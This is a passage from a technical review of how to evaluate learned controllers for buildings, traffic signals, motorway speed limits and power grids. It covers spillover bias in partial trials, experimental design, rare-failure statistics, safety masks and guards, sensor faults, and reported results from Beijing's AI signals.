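Spillover is easiest to calculate in buildings. Arash Khabbazi and Kevin Kircher do so in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, using a heat balance for each zone (a room or group of rooms):

Cᵢ dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(Tⱼ − Tᵢ) + qᵢ + wᵢ

Here Tᵢ is the temperature of zone i, and Cᵢ is the heat needed to warm it by one degree. The conductance αᵢⱼ is the heat that flows between zones i and j per degree of temperature difference, with the outdoors as zone 0. The heating system supplies qᵢ, and sunlight, people and appliances supply wᵢ.

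Suppose a new controller runs zone 1 and the old one keeps zone 2 at its usual temperature. Let x be the number of degrees by which zone 1 is colder than it would have been under the old controller. Writing the heat balance once for each controller and subtracting removes the weather, sunlight and occupants, which are the same in both cases. What remains is

heat saved in zone 1 = (α₁₀ + α₁₂)x + C₁ dx/dt

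extra heat needed in zone 2 = α₁₂x

heat saved in the whole building = α₁₀x + C₁ dx/dt

To get the saving in money, multiply each line by the price of heat and add up over the trial. If the price hardly changes, and zone 1 starts and ends at the temperature it would have had under the old controller, the C₁ terms add up to zero. This leaves

overestimate ÷ true saving = α₁₂ ÷ α₁₀

The building saves heat only by losing less of it outdoors. Zone 2's heating has to replace any heat that flows from zone 2 to zone 1. A room with no outside walls or roof therefore saves nothing at steady prices, even if its own meter shows lower use.

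The general theorem covers any number of zones and any pattern of prices. The overestimate is the sum of αᵢⱼ ∫ aⱼxᵢ dt over every pair of a controlled zone i and an uncontrolled zone j, where aⱼ is the price of heat in zone j.

Khabbazi and Kircher's example is a simulated building in Indiana during five very cold days in December 2022. The new controller controls the temperature in a quarter of the floor area. For each degree of difference, this zone loses 45 watts to the outdoors and 90 watts to the rest of the building. Making it one degree colder therefore saves 135 watts on its own meter, but the rest of the building needs 90 watts more, so the building as a whole saves only 45 watts.

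| | Old controller | New controller in zone 1 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 1 | $10.17 | $8.34 | $1.83 |
| Zone 2 | $30.49 | $31.70 | −$1.21 |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | $0.62 |

The apparent saving overstates the true one by 195%, close to the 200% expected from the conductance ratio. Using zone 2 as the comparison group would make the error worse. Zone 1's cost fell by 18% while zone 2's rose by 4%, so a proportional difference-in-differences estimate of the controller's saving in zone 1 would be 21%. The true saving is 1.5% of the building's heating cost.

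Many field trials are open to this error. Khabbazi and Kircher count 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings. The trials in 46 of these controlled only part of the building, and none of the 46 papers explicitly accounted for heat from neighbouring zones when reporting savings. Some earlier researchers had noticed the problem. In the early 1990s, one team precooled the floors next to its test floor to limit heat exchange, and another later extended its controls to the whole building.

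The error may also explain part of the gap between room-level savings (36%) and whole-building savings (15%) in the home trials that Pergantis and colleagues reviewed. A conductance ratio of 1.4 could produce a gap that large by itself, although the trials also differed in other ways.

### A whole winter with changing prices

In *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) tested the simple ratio over a simulated 90-day heating season. MPC controlled the ground floor of a two-storey house, and an ordinary thermostat kept the upper floor at 21 °C. They tried two kinds of heating, each with a flat tariff and one that varied by time of day. The conductance ratio was 1.905, so the simple formula predicted an overestimate of about 190% in every case.

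| Heating and tariff | Apparent saving | Extra cost upstairs | True saving | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump, time-of-use | $103 | $41 | $62 | 65% |
| Heat pump, flat | $83 | $54 | $29 | 186% |
| Electric resistance, time-of-use | $281 | $118 | $163 | 72% |
| Electric resistance, flat | $230 | $151 | $79 | 190% |

The ratio was accurate under the flat tariff but far too high under the time-of-use tariff. When prices vary, the controller can warm the ground floor while electricity is cheap and let it cool while electricity is expensive. This saves money for the whole house, so the C₁ term no longer adds up to zero. If r is the saving from shifting heating to cheaper hours divided by the saving from running the floor colder,

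relative overestimate = (α₁₂ ÷ α₁₀) ÷ (1 + r)

With the heat pump and time-of-use prices, shifting saved $41 and lower temperatures saved $21, so r was about 1.92 and the overestimate was 1.905 ÷ 2.92, or 65%. The ratio is therefore an upper bound when shifting saves money, but it can be too low when shifting costs money. For example, r is negative for a thermostat that lets a floor cool overnight, when electricity is cheap, and reheats it during the morning price peak.

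The formula also applies to learned controllers, because it depends only on temperatures and prices. But the house was simulated with the same equations used in the theorem, so the two were partly bound to agree. Khabbazi and Kircher say the theory still needs a field test. They consider the house a mild case, because zones in large buildings usually border more indoor zones and have less outside wall.

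### Queues, detours and new traffic

Roads have no fixed conductances, but a traffic signal can also move congestion to a neighbouring junction. Suppose 700 cars an hour reach a junction that can serve 600, so its queue grows by 100 cars an hour. A new policy raises its capacity to 700, but the next junction can serve only 650. The first queue stops growing, and a new one grows by 50 cars an hour at the next junction. An evaluation that used only the first junction's detectors would measure twice the real improvement.

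A queue can also delay people who are not in it. *Link-Based Multimodal Traffic Dynamics Model in Continuous-Time Framework* (2026) reports a simulation in which road traffic backing up at a junction added a total of 132 seconds to tram operation.

Drivers can carry effects much further by changing their routes. The clearest measurements of this come from tolls and carpool rules, which change traffic more abruptly than a signal controller does. After Jakarta ended its "three-in-one" carpool rule in April 2016, delays rose from 2.1 to 3.1 minutes per kilometre in the morning peak and from 2.8 to 5.3 in the evening, according to *Citywide effects of high-occupancy vehicle restrictions* (Hanna, 2017). Traffic also got worse on roads the rule had never covered, so an evaluator who used those roads for comparison would have underestimated the harm from ending the rule.

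New York began charging vehicles to enter the southern part of Manhattan in January 2025. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, estimated that the toll raised speeds inside the zone by 15%, using a weighted combination of other US cities as the comparison. They also estimated its effect on other roads in the region, grouped by the share of their traffic that used to continue into the zone. The last column below uses their estimates to show the result of comparing the zone with each group of roads instead.

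| Comparison roads | Toll's effect on those roads | Apparent effect inside the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Other cities | assumed to be none | +15% |
| Region's roads, 0–20% of traffic bound for the zone | +4% | +11% |
| Region's roads, 80–100% of traffic bound for the zone | +16% | −1% |
| Roads in the Bronx | −2.5% | +18% |

A comparison with the main approach roads would suggest that the toll had no effect. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (2025), a revised version by Cook's team, estimates that speeds rose 11% inside the zone and again finds that they rose outside it. Untolled trips greatly outnumber tolled ones, so their small gains make up most of the total benefit to drivers. A trial designed to exclude spillover would have missed most of what the policy achieved.

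The direction of spillover is hard to predict. Cook and colleagues cite one study that found less traffic on untolled roads leading into central London after its charge began, and another that found more traffic on alternative routes in Milan.

Faster roads may also induce new traffic. Cook and colleagues cite research in which extra road capacity did little to raise speeds because driving grew in proportion to capacity. Better signals also add capacity, but the evidence on how much traffic they induce is weaker. The California Air Resources Board warns in *Impacts of Traffic Operations Strategies on Passenger Vehicle Use* (2014) that signal coordination may increase driving and offset some of the cut in emissions. The Federal Highway Administration estimated the effect of better signal timing with figures from a travel model of Portland, Oregon, not measured traffic.

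One field study for the Illinois Department of Transportation counted traffic before and after adaptive signals replaced scheduled timings at five junctions in Champaign in 2017. Volume rose significantly in only 7% of the 57 groups of lanes and did not change significantly in 72%. This is mildly reassuring about the short term, but both counts come from the same year, and people may take longer to change how often they drive or where they live.

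*A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) simulates 28 signals in downtown Denver with drivers who respond to their recent journeys. It assumes that when a trip seems one minute shorter, the adjustable part of demand for it grows by about 5%. Traffic kept fluctuating from day to day even when the signal plan never changed, as drivers responded to one another. The study shows why a policy tuned to today's traffic may face different traffic once it is running, but it doesn't establish the size of the difference because the 5% is assumed.

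Spillover also makes it risky to extrapolate from a partial trial to a whole city. In simulations reproduced in *Autonomous discovery of traffic laws with AI traffic scientists* (2026), the benefit of adaptive signals grew roughly with the logarithm of the share of junctions that had them, so later junctions added less than the first ones. If that holds in a real city, multiplying the gain from a tenth of its junctions by ten would overstate the gain from all of them.

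In water and power networks, physical flows can carry a controller's effects into uncontrolled areas. Suppose a gate run by a learned controller prevents a 500-cubic-metre sewer overflow by sending the water downstream, where the next tank has room for only 300. The other 200 cubic metres overflow there, so total overflow falls by only 300. Similarly, reducing the load on one power line can push current onto parallel lines. Engineers can often measure this spillover directly with flow meters at the edge of the controlled area. Traffic counters can't directly measure how many drivers a controller diverts, because they don't show who would have taken another route without it.

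### Measuring a larger area

The most reliable remedy is to measure everywhere the controller could have an effect. A meter for the whole simulated house would have included the extra $41 spent upstairs. But measuring more widely makes the saving harder to detect. The heat pump's apparent saving was 29% of the ground floor's heating cost, while the true saving was 5.8% of the whole house's. If the daily variation is the same in percentage terms, detecting a 5.8% saving takes about 26 times as many days as detecting a 29% saving.

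The evaluator can instead meter only the controlled zone and subtract the estimated spillover. Khabbazi and Kircher's method requires the zone's temperatures, the price of heat and the conductance to neighbouring zones, but conductance is hard to estimate in a real building. In the five-day example, where the true saving is $0.62, a conductance estimate 25% too high or too low would give a saving of $0.32 or $0.92, respectively.

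For a city, the evaluator also has to decide how far away to look for comparison areas. Nearby areas have similar weather and local events but are more exposed to spillover. Other cities avoid the spillover but may have different traffic patterns. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) shows that the choice of comparison areas can change the result. When the study compared Manhattan with areas chosen by location, visits appeared to fall by 6.46% after the toll began. When it grouped areas by how people travel between them, it found no significant change.

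Local events can also affect the controlled area but not a distant comparison area. While the toll was in force, New York's fire department told ambulance crews to take patients to the nearest hospital. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) say in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* that this biased ordinary difference-in-differences estimates of the toll's effect on ambulance response times. Their own design, based on the zone's boundary, avoided the bias. Such designs are normally the most exposed to spillover, but the team found little sign of slower responses in adjacent areas.

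### Clusters and buffer zones

If spillover reaches only nearby places, the evaluator can assign controllers to whole clusters of junctions. *Balancing Interference and Correlation in Spatial Experimental Designs* (2025) studies this approach for ride-hailing, assuming that each region affects only its immediate neighbours. A region then shows the full effect of a policy only if all its neighbours have the same policy. If a separate coin toss decides each region's policy, the chance that a region and its four neighbours all match is 1 in 16. Assigning policies by cluster makes such matches much more common.

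Places at the edge of a cluster are still exposed to the other controller, so evaluators often leave them out of the analysis. Medical researchers call this a "fried egg" design, with the measured area as the yolk. The design discards a lot of data. In a district of six by six junctions, the policy still has to run at all 36, but leaving out the outer ring reduces the number measured to 16, and leaving out two rings reduces it to four.

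A trial with buffer zones also cannot show whether the zones are wide enough. Watson, Hancock and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Spillover*, find that a trial of this kind can often reveal how spillover changes with distance but not its overall level. If every comparison district improves by 2% because of the policy elsewhere, the data look the same as if those districts had been 2% better all along. More sensors or a longer trial would not distinguish the two cases. The evaluator needs some places beyond the policy's reach, or another source of information about the overall level of spillover.

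Another option is to pair similar corridors and toss a coin to decide which one in each pair gets the learned controller. This works well if the two corridors' traffic usually rises and falls together. However, the best match for a main road is often a parallel road nearby, which is also where its drivers go when they change route. A more distant road is less likely to receive those drivers, but it is usually less similar.

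An evaluator can also rule out bad allocations before drawing one at random. *Inspection-Guided Randomization* (2024) scores candidate allocations for the spillover predicted from local knowledge, so a city could exclude any that put different controllers on two parallel roads. The statistical test must use the same restricted list of allocations.

### Why ten districts are a small sample

Sensors in the same district are affected by the same roadworks, school holidays and football matches, so even thousands of them can provide little information. Suppose a city runs the learned policy in five districts and the existing controller in five others, with 500 sensors in each district. Each sensor records the percentage change in delay since the previous year. Causes that affect a whole district make these changes vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and causes specific to each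 sensor add independent variation with a standard deviation of 20 points.

standard deviation of a district's average = √(5² + 20² ÷ 500) = 5.1 points

standard error of the comparison = 5.1 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 3.2 points

With only ten districts, the 95% margin of error is about ±7.4 points. It would be ±1.1 points if all 5,000 sensors were independent, so the network provides about as much information as 165 independent sensors. Installing ten times as many sensors would reduce the margin only to ±7.3 points, because averaging more sensors does not remove the effect of a cause that affects the whole district.

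This trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% cut in delay. The city would need about 35 districts to have the same chance of detecting a 5% cut. It could also use past records or matched pairs to reduce the variation between districts.

A large number of readings can mislead when they come from only a few places. In *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes*, Prajapati (2026) studied the New York toll using 2,520 hourly traffic counts from only three road segments inside the toll zone and three outside it. The main estimate was a 42% fall in traffic, with a 95% interval from a 76% fall to a 44% rise. Simple averages of the same counts suggest a fall of about 18%. When Prajapati repeated the analysis with a false start date a year before the toll, the apparent fall was even larger, though not statistically significant. Prajapati acknowledges that drivers probably switched routes, which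 would violate the assumption that the toll did not affect traffic on the segments outside the zone.

Randomisation tests also can't produce small p-values when there are few places. Six places can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even the most extreme result has a two-sided p-value of 10%. Ten districts can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, which lowers the minimum p-value to 0.8%. Five matched pairs allow only 32 allocations, and the minimum is 6%, so a city using matched pairs needs at least six of them to reach the usual 5% level.

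Assigning controllers to districts afresh every day or week gives many more comparisons but, like any switchback, cannot show slow changes in drivers' habits.

### Rolling out in random order

A city that intends to install the policy everywhere can still evaluate it by installing it in stages, in random order. For example, it could draw lots to switch two of its ten districts each month, and each month compare the districts that have switched with those still waiting. The 113,400 possible orders are enough for a randomisation test.

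This design takes longer than switching every district at once, and the incumbent controller must stay in service throughout. The comparison weakens when only two districts are still waiting, and ends once they switch. Engineers will be tempted to start with the easiest or neediest districts, which would bring back the selection problems that random order is meant to avoid. If they also improve the software during the rollout, later districts will get a different policy from earlier ones.

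Spillover can remain hidden throughout the rollout. Suppose the policy cuts delay by 10 percentage points in its own district and by 1 point in each of the others. When n districts have switched, each of them has improved by 10 + (n − 1) points, and each waiting district by n points:

difference between the groups = 10 + (n − 1) − n = 9 points

The difference between controlled and uncontrolled districts is 9 points every month, but the complete rollout cuts delay by 19 points in every district. The comparison misses the other 10 points because they look like a gradual citywide improvement, which the usual adjustment for calendar time removes. Watson and colleagues identify this problem in standard analyses of staggered rollouts.

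If spillover weakens with distance, the city can detect some of it by checking whether waiting districts change when a neighbour switches. To estimate the rest, it needs comparison areas that the policy cannot affect, such as similar towns that keep their old controllers. The city should choose those towns and start collecting their data before the first district switches.

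## Testing for rare failures and unsafe actions

A good average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a signal policy saves 20,000 drivers 5 seconds each per day, or about 2,500 hours over a 90-day trial. On one of those days it mishandles a blocked lane and delays 2,000 drivers by half an hour each, a total of 1,000 hours. The policy still saves about 1,500 hours overall. If the failure injures a pedestrian instead, average delay may not change.

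### What 90 days without a failure shows

Most trials are too short for rare failures to occur. If a harmful event has probability p on any day, and days are independent, the chance of n days without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still gives a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 90 days without a harmful event, the true rate could still be as high as one every 30 days, at 95% confidence. This estimate comes from the statistical rule of three, which divides three by the length of the event-free period. By the same rule, a city would need three years without an event to show that the rate is below one a year.

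Testing at more sites helps less than it seems to. Thirty junctions running for 90 days give 2,700 junction-days, and if no events occur, the upper limit on the event rate is one per 900 junction-days. A city that installed the policy at 900 junctions could still average one event a day. Junctions that share a storm or a software fault are also not independent, so the real limit is higher.

The rule also assumes that future days will be like the trial days. A trial from April to June without failures doesn't show how the controller handles snow. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever engineers change the policy, so a controller that retrains every night would never accumulate more than one day. Evaluators therefore have to block the unsafe actions they can specify and create difficult conditions on purpose, rather than just wait for rare failures.

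### Masks, guards and handback

Engineers can restrict a policy before it chooses an action, correct its choice afterwards, or take control away from it.

A mask prevents the controller from choosing forbidden actions, as in Kwesiga and colleagues' simulated junction. It replaces the network's score for each forbidden action with a large negative number before the software converts the scores to probabilities, which makes that action's probability effectively zero. If three phase pairs have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the mask removes the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

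Masks work well for rules that software can check immediately, such as a minimum green time. They can block an action that would cause a jam ten minutes later only if something predicts the jam.

A safety guard checks the chosen action and replaces it if it breaks a rule. If that isn't enough, the incumbent controller takes over. In Luo and colleagues' cooling trials, control could return to the old rules automatically, and either the research team or Trane could also switch the learned controller off by hand. It then stayed off until Trane switched it back on.

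### The guards on Interstate 24

The variable speed limit system near Nashville uses one mask and three guards, which Zhang and colleagues apply in this order:

1. The mask limits how fast speed limits step down. Under federal rules, the limit may fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next as drivers approach slow traffic. The mask therefore removes any limit more than 10 mph above the one chosen for the next gantry downstream.
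2. Speed matching keeps limits close to actual traffic speeds. If the policy chooses 30 mph, the guard substitutes the traffic speed rounded up to the next multiple of ten, while still obeying the step-down rule. It also substitutes the rounded speed if the policy chooses 70 mph on a crowded road.
3. A cap enforces the local maximum, which is 70 mph on most of the route but 65 or 55 on some stretches. Operators can lower it for roadworks.
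4. Bounce correction removes a single gantry that shows a higher limit than both its neighbours. For example, it changes 30, 60, 50 to 30, 50, 50.

The example below uses invented traffic speeds. Drivers pass gantry A first, but the software starts at F and works back.

| Gantry | Traffic speed (mph) | Limits the mask allows | Policy's choice | Correction | Posted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
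| A | 37 | 30–70 | 40 | none | 40 |
| B | 56 | 30–60 | 60 | bounce correction | 50 |
| C | 44 | 30–50 | 30 | speed matching | 50 |
| D | 38 | 30–40 | 40 | none | 40 |
| E | 25 | 30–70 | 30 | none | 30 |
| F | 62 | 30–70 | 70 | local cap of 55 | 55 |

At gantry C, the speed-matching guard raises the limit. This guard exists so that the state can easily explain the limits to drivers, and it doesn't always make the policy more cautious.

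The team's 2025 paper sets the bounced limit to the higher of its two neighbours, but the formula in the 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues uses the lower one. In the example, the 2024 formula would set B to 40, leaving C at 50 with 40 on both sides, so the correction would create a new bounce. Because such small details can matter, an evaluator should check the guard's code, which the team has published.

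### How often the policy's choice reached the road

Zhang and colleagues counted the guards' corrections in 34 million decisions between March and September 2024.

| Gantries and hours | Policy's choice stood | Speed matching | Local cap | Bounce correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound, 70 mph maximum, all day | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Westbound, 70 mph maximum, peak | 93.0% | 5.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
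| Eastbound, 70 mph maximum, all day | 97.6% | 2.1% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Eastbound, 70 mph maximum, peak | 86.5% | 11.7% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Westbound, all gantries, all day | 81.3% | 1.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% |
| Eastbound, all gantries, all day | 87.4% | 2.6% | 9.6% | 0.4% |

The paper's headline figure of 98% leaves out gantries with a maximum below 70 mph. Excluding them is reasonable for judging the policy, because it was trained as if every gantry could show 70 mph, and the lower cap corrects its choice whenever the road is clear. The 81.3% figure better describes how often the policy's own choice reached westbound drivers.

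The all-day averages also make the policy look better than it is at peak times. On an empty road at 3 am, 70 mph is an easy choice and the guards rarely need to override it. In the eastbound peak, they replaced 13.5% of the policy's choices, compared with 2.4% over the whole day. If that peak lasts four hours, it accounts for about 94% of the day's corrections. An evaluator should ask for the override share in the hours when the right action is not obvious.

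Even the peak figure omits some corrections, because the count treats a choice made after masking as the policy's own. Logging the network's scores before masking would show how often it scored a forbidden limit highest.

The trial therefore tested the policy, the mask and the guards as one controller. The 88.6% correct-warning rate measured on this road applies to that combination, so another state using the same network with different guards would need to measure the rate again.

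### Writing down the limits of a cooling plant

Road agencies already have written rules for speed limits, but Luo and colleagues had to draw up most of the rules for their plants with the facility managers, who had never needed to state them so precisely. The managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable, but they struggled to list every unacceptable one in advance.

The final list had 59 constraints on actions, such as a chiller setting of at most 42 °F, and 24 on observations, such as a limit on the water temperature over the following 15 minutes. Software can guarantee that the controller's requests meet the action constraints, but meeting the observation constraints depends on predictions of what happens next. One temperature limit was a nested formula with six other quantities, some of which the managers could change.

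The software allowed for uncertainty by adding the spread of its ten networks' predictions to their average. If the limit is 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.2 °F, a spread of 0.5 degrees gives 44.7 and the action passes, but a spread of 1.0 gives 45.2 and the software discards it. This helps only if the networks' predictions differ when they are wrong, and ten networks trained on the same poor data can all make the same error.

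Some constraints conflicted and left the learned controller with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the incumbent rule-based controller broke them too. Overall, the learned controller satisfied the observation constraints about as often as the incumbent. An evaluator should therefore check the proposed limits against the incumbent's records before the trial. If the incumbent breaches a limit in, say, 2% of hours, either the limit is wrong or the plant already has a problem, and requiring zero breaches from the new controller would be unfair.

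### Failed and misleading sensors

Sensor failure is too common to treat as a rare scenario. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which 25% produced no data. The rest were missing 29% of their measurements on average, so about 53% of the expected data arrived.

Their own simulations added random errors to the vehicle counts that controllers received. The table shows average travel time in seconds when the errors had a standard deviation of 5. Fixed-time signals ignore the counts, so the errors can't affect them.

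| Network | Learned, accurate counts | Learned, noisy counts | Max-pressure, noisy counts | Fixed-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, 1 junction | 127 | 1,107 | 130 | 183 |
| Cologne, 1 junction | 55 | 56 | 68 | 114 |
| Ingolstadt, 7 junctions | 83 | 334 | 98 | 107 |
| Hangzhou, 16 junctions | 359 | 511 | 378 | 559 |

The same learning method was almost unaffected in Cologne but failed badly in Bullhead City. Retraining with random sensor faults cut Bullhead City's travel time to 142 seconds, but the same retraining raised travel time at a single junction in Ingolstadt from 40 seconds to 95. These results come from single training runs, but differences this large are a good reason to test each site separately.

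They also show the value of a simple fallback. If Bullhead City's counts were this noisy 5% of the time, the learned policy would average 176 seconds, barely better than fixed-time control. Switching to the fixed plan during those periods would lower the average to 130 seconds, assuming that the software detects the bad data and that switching adds no delay. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier design that similarly switches to a cyclic policy when the observations are poor.

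The pattern of failures matters as well as their number. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) tested controllers with sensors that failed in bursts. In one scenario, the sensors were out about 16% of the time, for 20 time steps on average. In another, they had a 0.1% chance of failing and a 0.5% chance of recovering at each step, so they were out for about the same share of the time, but each outage lasted 200 steps on average. A policy can often handle a short outage by relying on other readings, but during a long one, an undetected queue may fill the road. Controllers trained without sensor failures were very unreliable.

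Partial detector failures are harder to notice than complete ones. In *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026), the share of vehicles that a faulty detector missed mattered much more than the share of lanes with faulty detectors. A controller that also used data from connected vehicles handled these faults better than one that relied on detectors alone.

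A learned controller can also come to depend on a sensor error. At one cooling plant, a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor, where the water could be no warmer than 45 °F. Luo and colleagues' software learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced 45 °F at the main sensor. This was efficient, but if a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would send out water at 47 °F until the software adjusted. Stress tests should therefore include sensor repairs as well as sensor failures.

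Falsified data are a harder problem because an attacker can choose the most damaging readings. On Interstate 24, a false radar speed of 25 mph could lead the policy to choose 30 mph, and the speed-matching guard would allow it because it uses the same radar speed. A guard can detect bad data only if it has another source to compare them with.

### Lost messages, blocked roads and broken power lines

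Controllers that coordinate with their neighbours also need testing with lost or delayed messages. *HALight* (2026) reports such a test for a learned traffic-signal controller that trained with perfect communication. Losing up to half of the messages, or delaying them by up to five steps, changed average travel time by less than about 0.6 seconds. The controller may be robust, or the messages may be of little use to it. Cutting off all messages would help to distinguish these explanations. If that made no difference either, the city could save the cost of the communication link.

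Blocked lanes caused much larger losses. Nguyen and colleagues simulated two random incidents per hour, with drivers who slowed down, changed lanes or took another route. The table gives average travel times in seconds without and with incidents. The greedy rule gives a green light to the phase with the most approaching vehicles.

| Network | Fixed-time | Greedy rule | IDQN | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
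| Regular grid, 16 junctions | 205 → 214 | 145 → 161 | 146 → 192 | 216 → 234 |
| Cologne, 3 junctions | 76 → 117 | 135 → 158 | 92 → 150 | 88 → 127 |
| Ingolstadt, 21 junctions | 295 → 309 | 302 → 334 | 243 → 263 | 253 → 282 |

On the grid, IDQN matched the greedy rule in normal traffic but was 31 seconds slower with incidents. Testing only on ordinary days would have missed this difference. In Ingolstadt, IDQN was the fastest of the four controllers in both conditions, so learned control does not always handle incidents poorly. The figures for learned controllers come from their best stretches of training, so they probably overstate how well the controllers would perform in service.

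Nguyen and colleagues found that adding incidents to the training data did not improve later performance under incidents unless the method had some explicit way to recognise them. Demand surges may be easier to prepare for, since an earlier study they cite found that a policy at a single junction handled sudden surges if its training had included them.

Power-grid researchers build failures into their standard tests. In *RL2Grid* (2025), a controller must keep a simulated grid running for a month in five-minute steps, or about 8,640 decisions, while lines disconnect at random. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), an automated opponent cuts one line at a time, then waits before the next attack. The 118-bus test in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) is harsher because it can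 cut up to three lines in a single step, with at most one in each area.

Survival is a more informative metric here than average loading. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 16 versions of one learned controller, none of which completed a test episode. They survived only about 5% of the steps, but the table records overloads in less than 1%, so someone who saw only the overload figure could think the controllers were doing well.

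Testing random failures may also miss the worst combination. A 14-bus test grid with 20 lines has 1,140 possible sets of three failed lines, few enough to simulate them all. With 1,000 lines there are about 166 million, so the evaluator has to search for damaging cases. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) uses a perturbation agent, software that disturbs the controller during testing, and maps the areas of the grid most vulnerable to it. Such a search is good at finding weaknesses, but the share of attacks that succeed doesn't estimate how often failures will happen in service.

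### Releasing a new version in Tennessee

The Interstate 24 team keeps five separate copies of its software environment, for development, testing, demonstration, live operation and a mirror of the live system. Each new version goes through the following steps:

1. Developers debug it on live traffic data in the development environment, where it cannot change any signs.
2. It spends its month of shadow operation in the testing environment at Vanderbilt University, while the team watches its decisions and evaluates its performance.
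3. The team connects it to the state's current traffic management software and works through a checklist of required responses and behaviours.
4. If it passes, the state transportation department installs it on the live system. The mirror lets the team monitor it and respond quickly to disruptions.

The traffic management software also checks every set of limits before posting it, which gives some protection against a bug in the guards themselves.

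This procedure is thorough for a research deployment and should catch crashes, incompatible messages and frequent bad decisions. By the rule of three, however, a month without faults rules out only faults that occur more often than about once in ten days. Replaying the same set of difficult days through every version would improve the procedure. The set could include days with crashes, snowstorms, dead sensors or any situation that an earlier version handled badly.

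### Proofs, fallbacks and the cost of caution

Formal verification can prove that software obeys a stated rule for every input in a given range, including cases that no trial will reach. The Interstate 24 guards are simple enough for this. Four neighbouring gantries with five possible limits each have only 625 combinations, so a computer can check them all. The new bounce in the earlier example takes four gantries to see, so checking groups of three would miss it.

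The policy itself is harder to verify, though its five inputs and five possible outputs make it a better candidate for verification than most neural networks. An engineer might prove that it never chooses 70 mph when the radar readings show slow, dense traffic. But that proof wouldn't establish that the radar is accurate or that drivers will slow down in response to the sign.

Simple fallback rules are easier to understand, but they need testing too. The incumbent controller may have to take over in conditions that it would never have created, such as a nearly empty reservoir or a long queue on a side road. Operators should rehearse returning control to it at a busy time, since that is when they are most likely to need to.

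The main objection to tight guards is that they can remove the gains that justified a learned controller. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that speed matching rules out more unusual strategies for dissolving congestion waves. The guards also intervene most at peak times, when a better strategy would help most. Suppose a policy would save 10% without guards, and the guards replace 13.5% of its choices with the incumbent's. The policy would still save 8.65% if the gain were spread evenly over all choices, but only 5% if the replaced choices produced half of it.

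The evidence so far suggests that sensible limits often reduce performance only slightly. Kwesiga and colleagues' policy beat actuated control on familiar traffic while obeying the usual minimum greens and clearance intervals. In Al Rafi and colleagues' tests, some phase-order rules did little harm even though they forbade about 43% of phase changes and the policies had trained without them. The team's remedies worked better with a mask that substituted the policy's best permitted choice than with simply holding the current phase. It therefore makes sense to include the mask and guards in training, so that the policy learns to work within them.

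Engineers can look for guards that are too strict by logging each correction and estimating in simulation what the controller's original action would have achieved. If one guard accounts for most of the lost benefit and prevents little harm, they can propose relaxing it. On Interstate 24, for example, looser speed matching might produce earlier warnings but also more false ones, so the team would have to measure both effects again before using the change on the road.

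## What operators report from systems in service

Systems in daily service cover more junctions than most trials, and some have run for years, so their results could be useful to a city choosing a controller. But operators usually publish only one or two percentages and little about how they got them. To judge these figures, a reader needs to know whether the controller uses reinforcement learning at all, what it replaced, how long the comparison lasted, who measured the results and whether outsiders can check the data.

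### Beijing's AI signals

Haidian, a district in north-west Beijing, uses AI signal control at 19 junctions, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). At 13 of them, in the Sidaokou area, speed rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%.

The two figures may be nearly the same measurement. A 21% rise in speed cuts travel time over a given distance by about 17% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.21). The newspaper doesn't define the index, but many congestion indices divide actual travel time by the travel time on an empty road, and an index of that kind would also fall by about 17%.

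Beijing Daily reports that roadside sensors track vehicles through the area, and a large AI model uses the flow, queues and congestion to produce about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds. At a congested junction, the system can extend a green light by 1 to 15 seconds. The description is too general to tell whether the system uses reinforcement learning. It could include a policy learned from rewards, but software could also generate the 200 plans and pick one using an ordinary traffic model.

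The newspaper contrasts the new system with signals that repeat one fixed plan all day. If the 13 junctions ran one fixed plan before, separate plans for peak and quiet hours might have achieved part of the gain. The newspaper names no evaluator or measurement period. The platform also tracks vehicles from camera to camera to catch illegal U-turns, and better enforcement could speed up traffic under any signal plan.

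Chaoyang, a district in the east of the city, has a larger system. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) reports that 62 junctions adopted it between June and late August. Five software "agents" handle coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation, using data from navigation services and roadside video. In reinforcement learning, an "agent" is the learner that acts and receives a reward. Here the word seems to mean a software component with its own task, so it doesn't indicate whether the system uses reinforcement learning.

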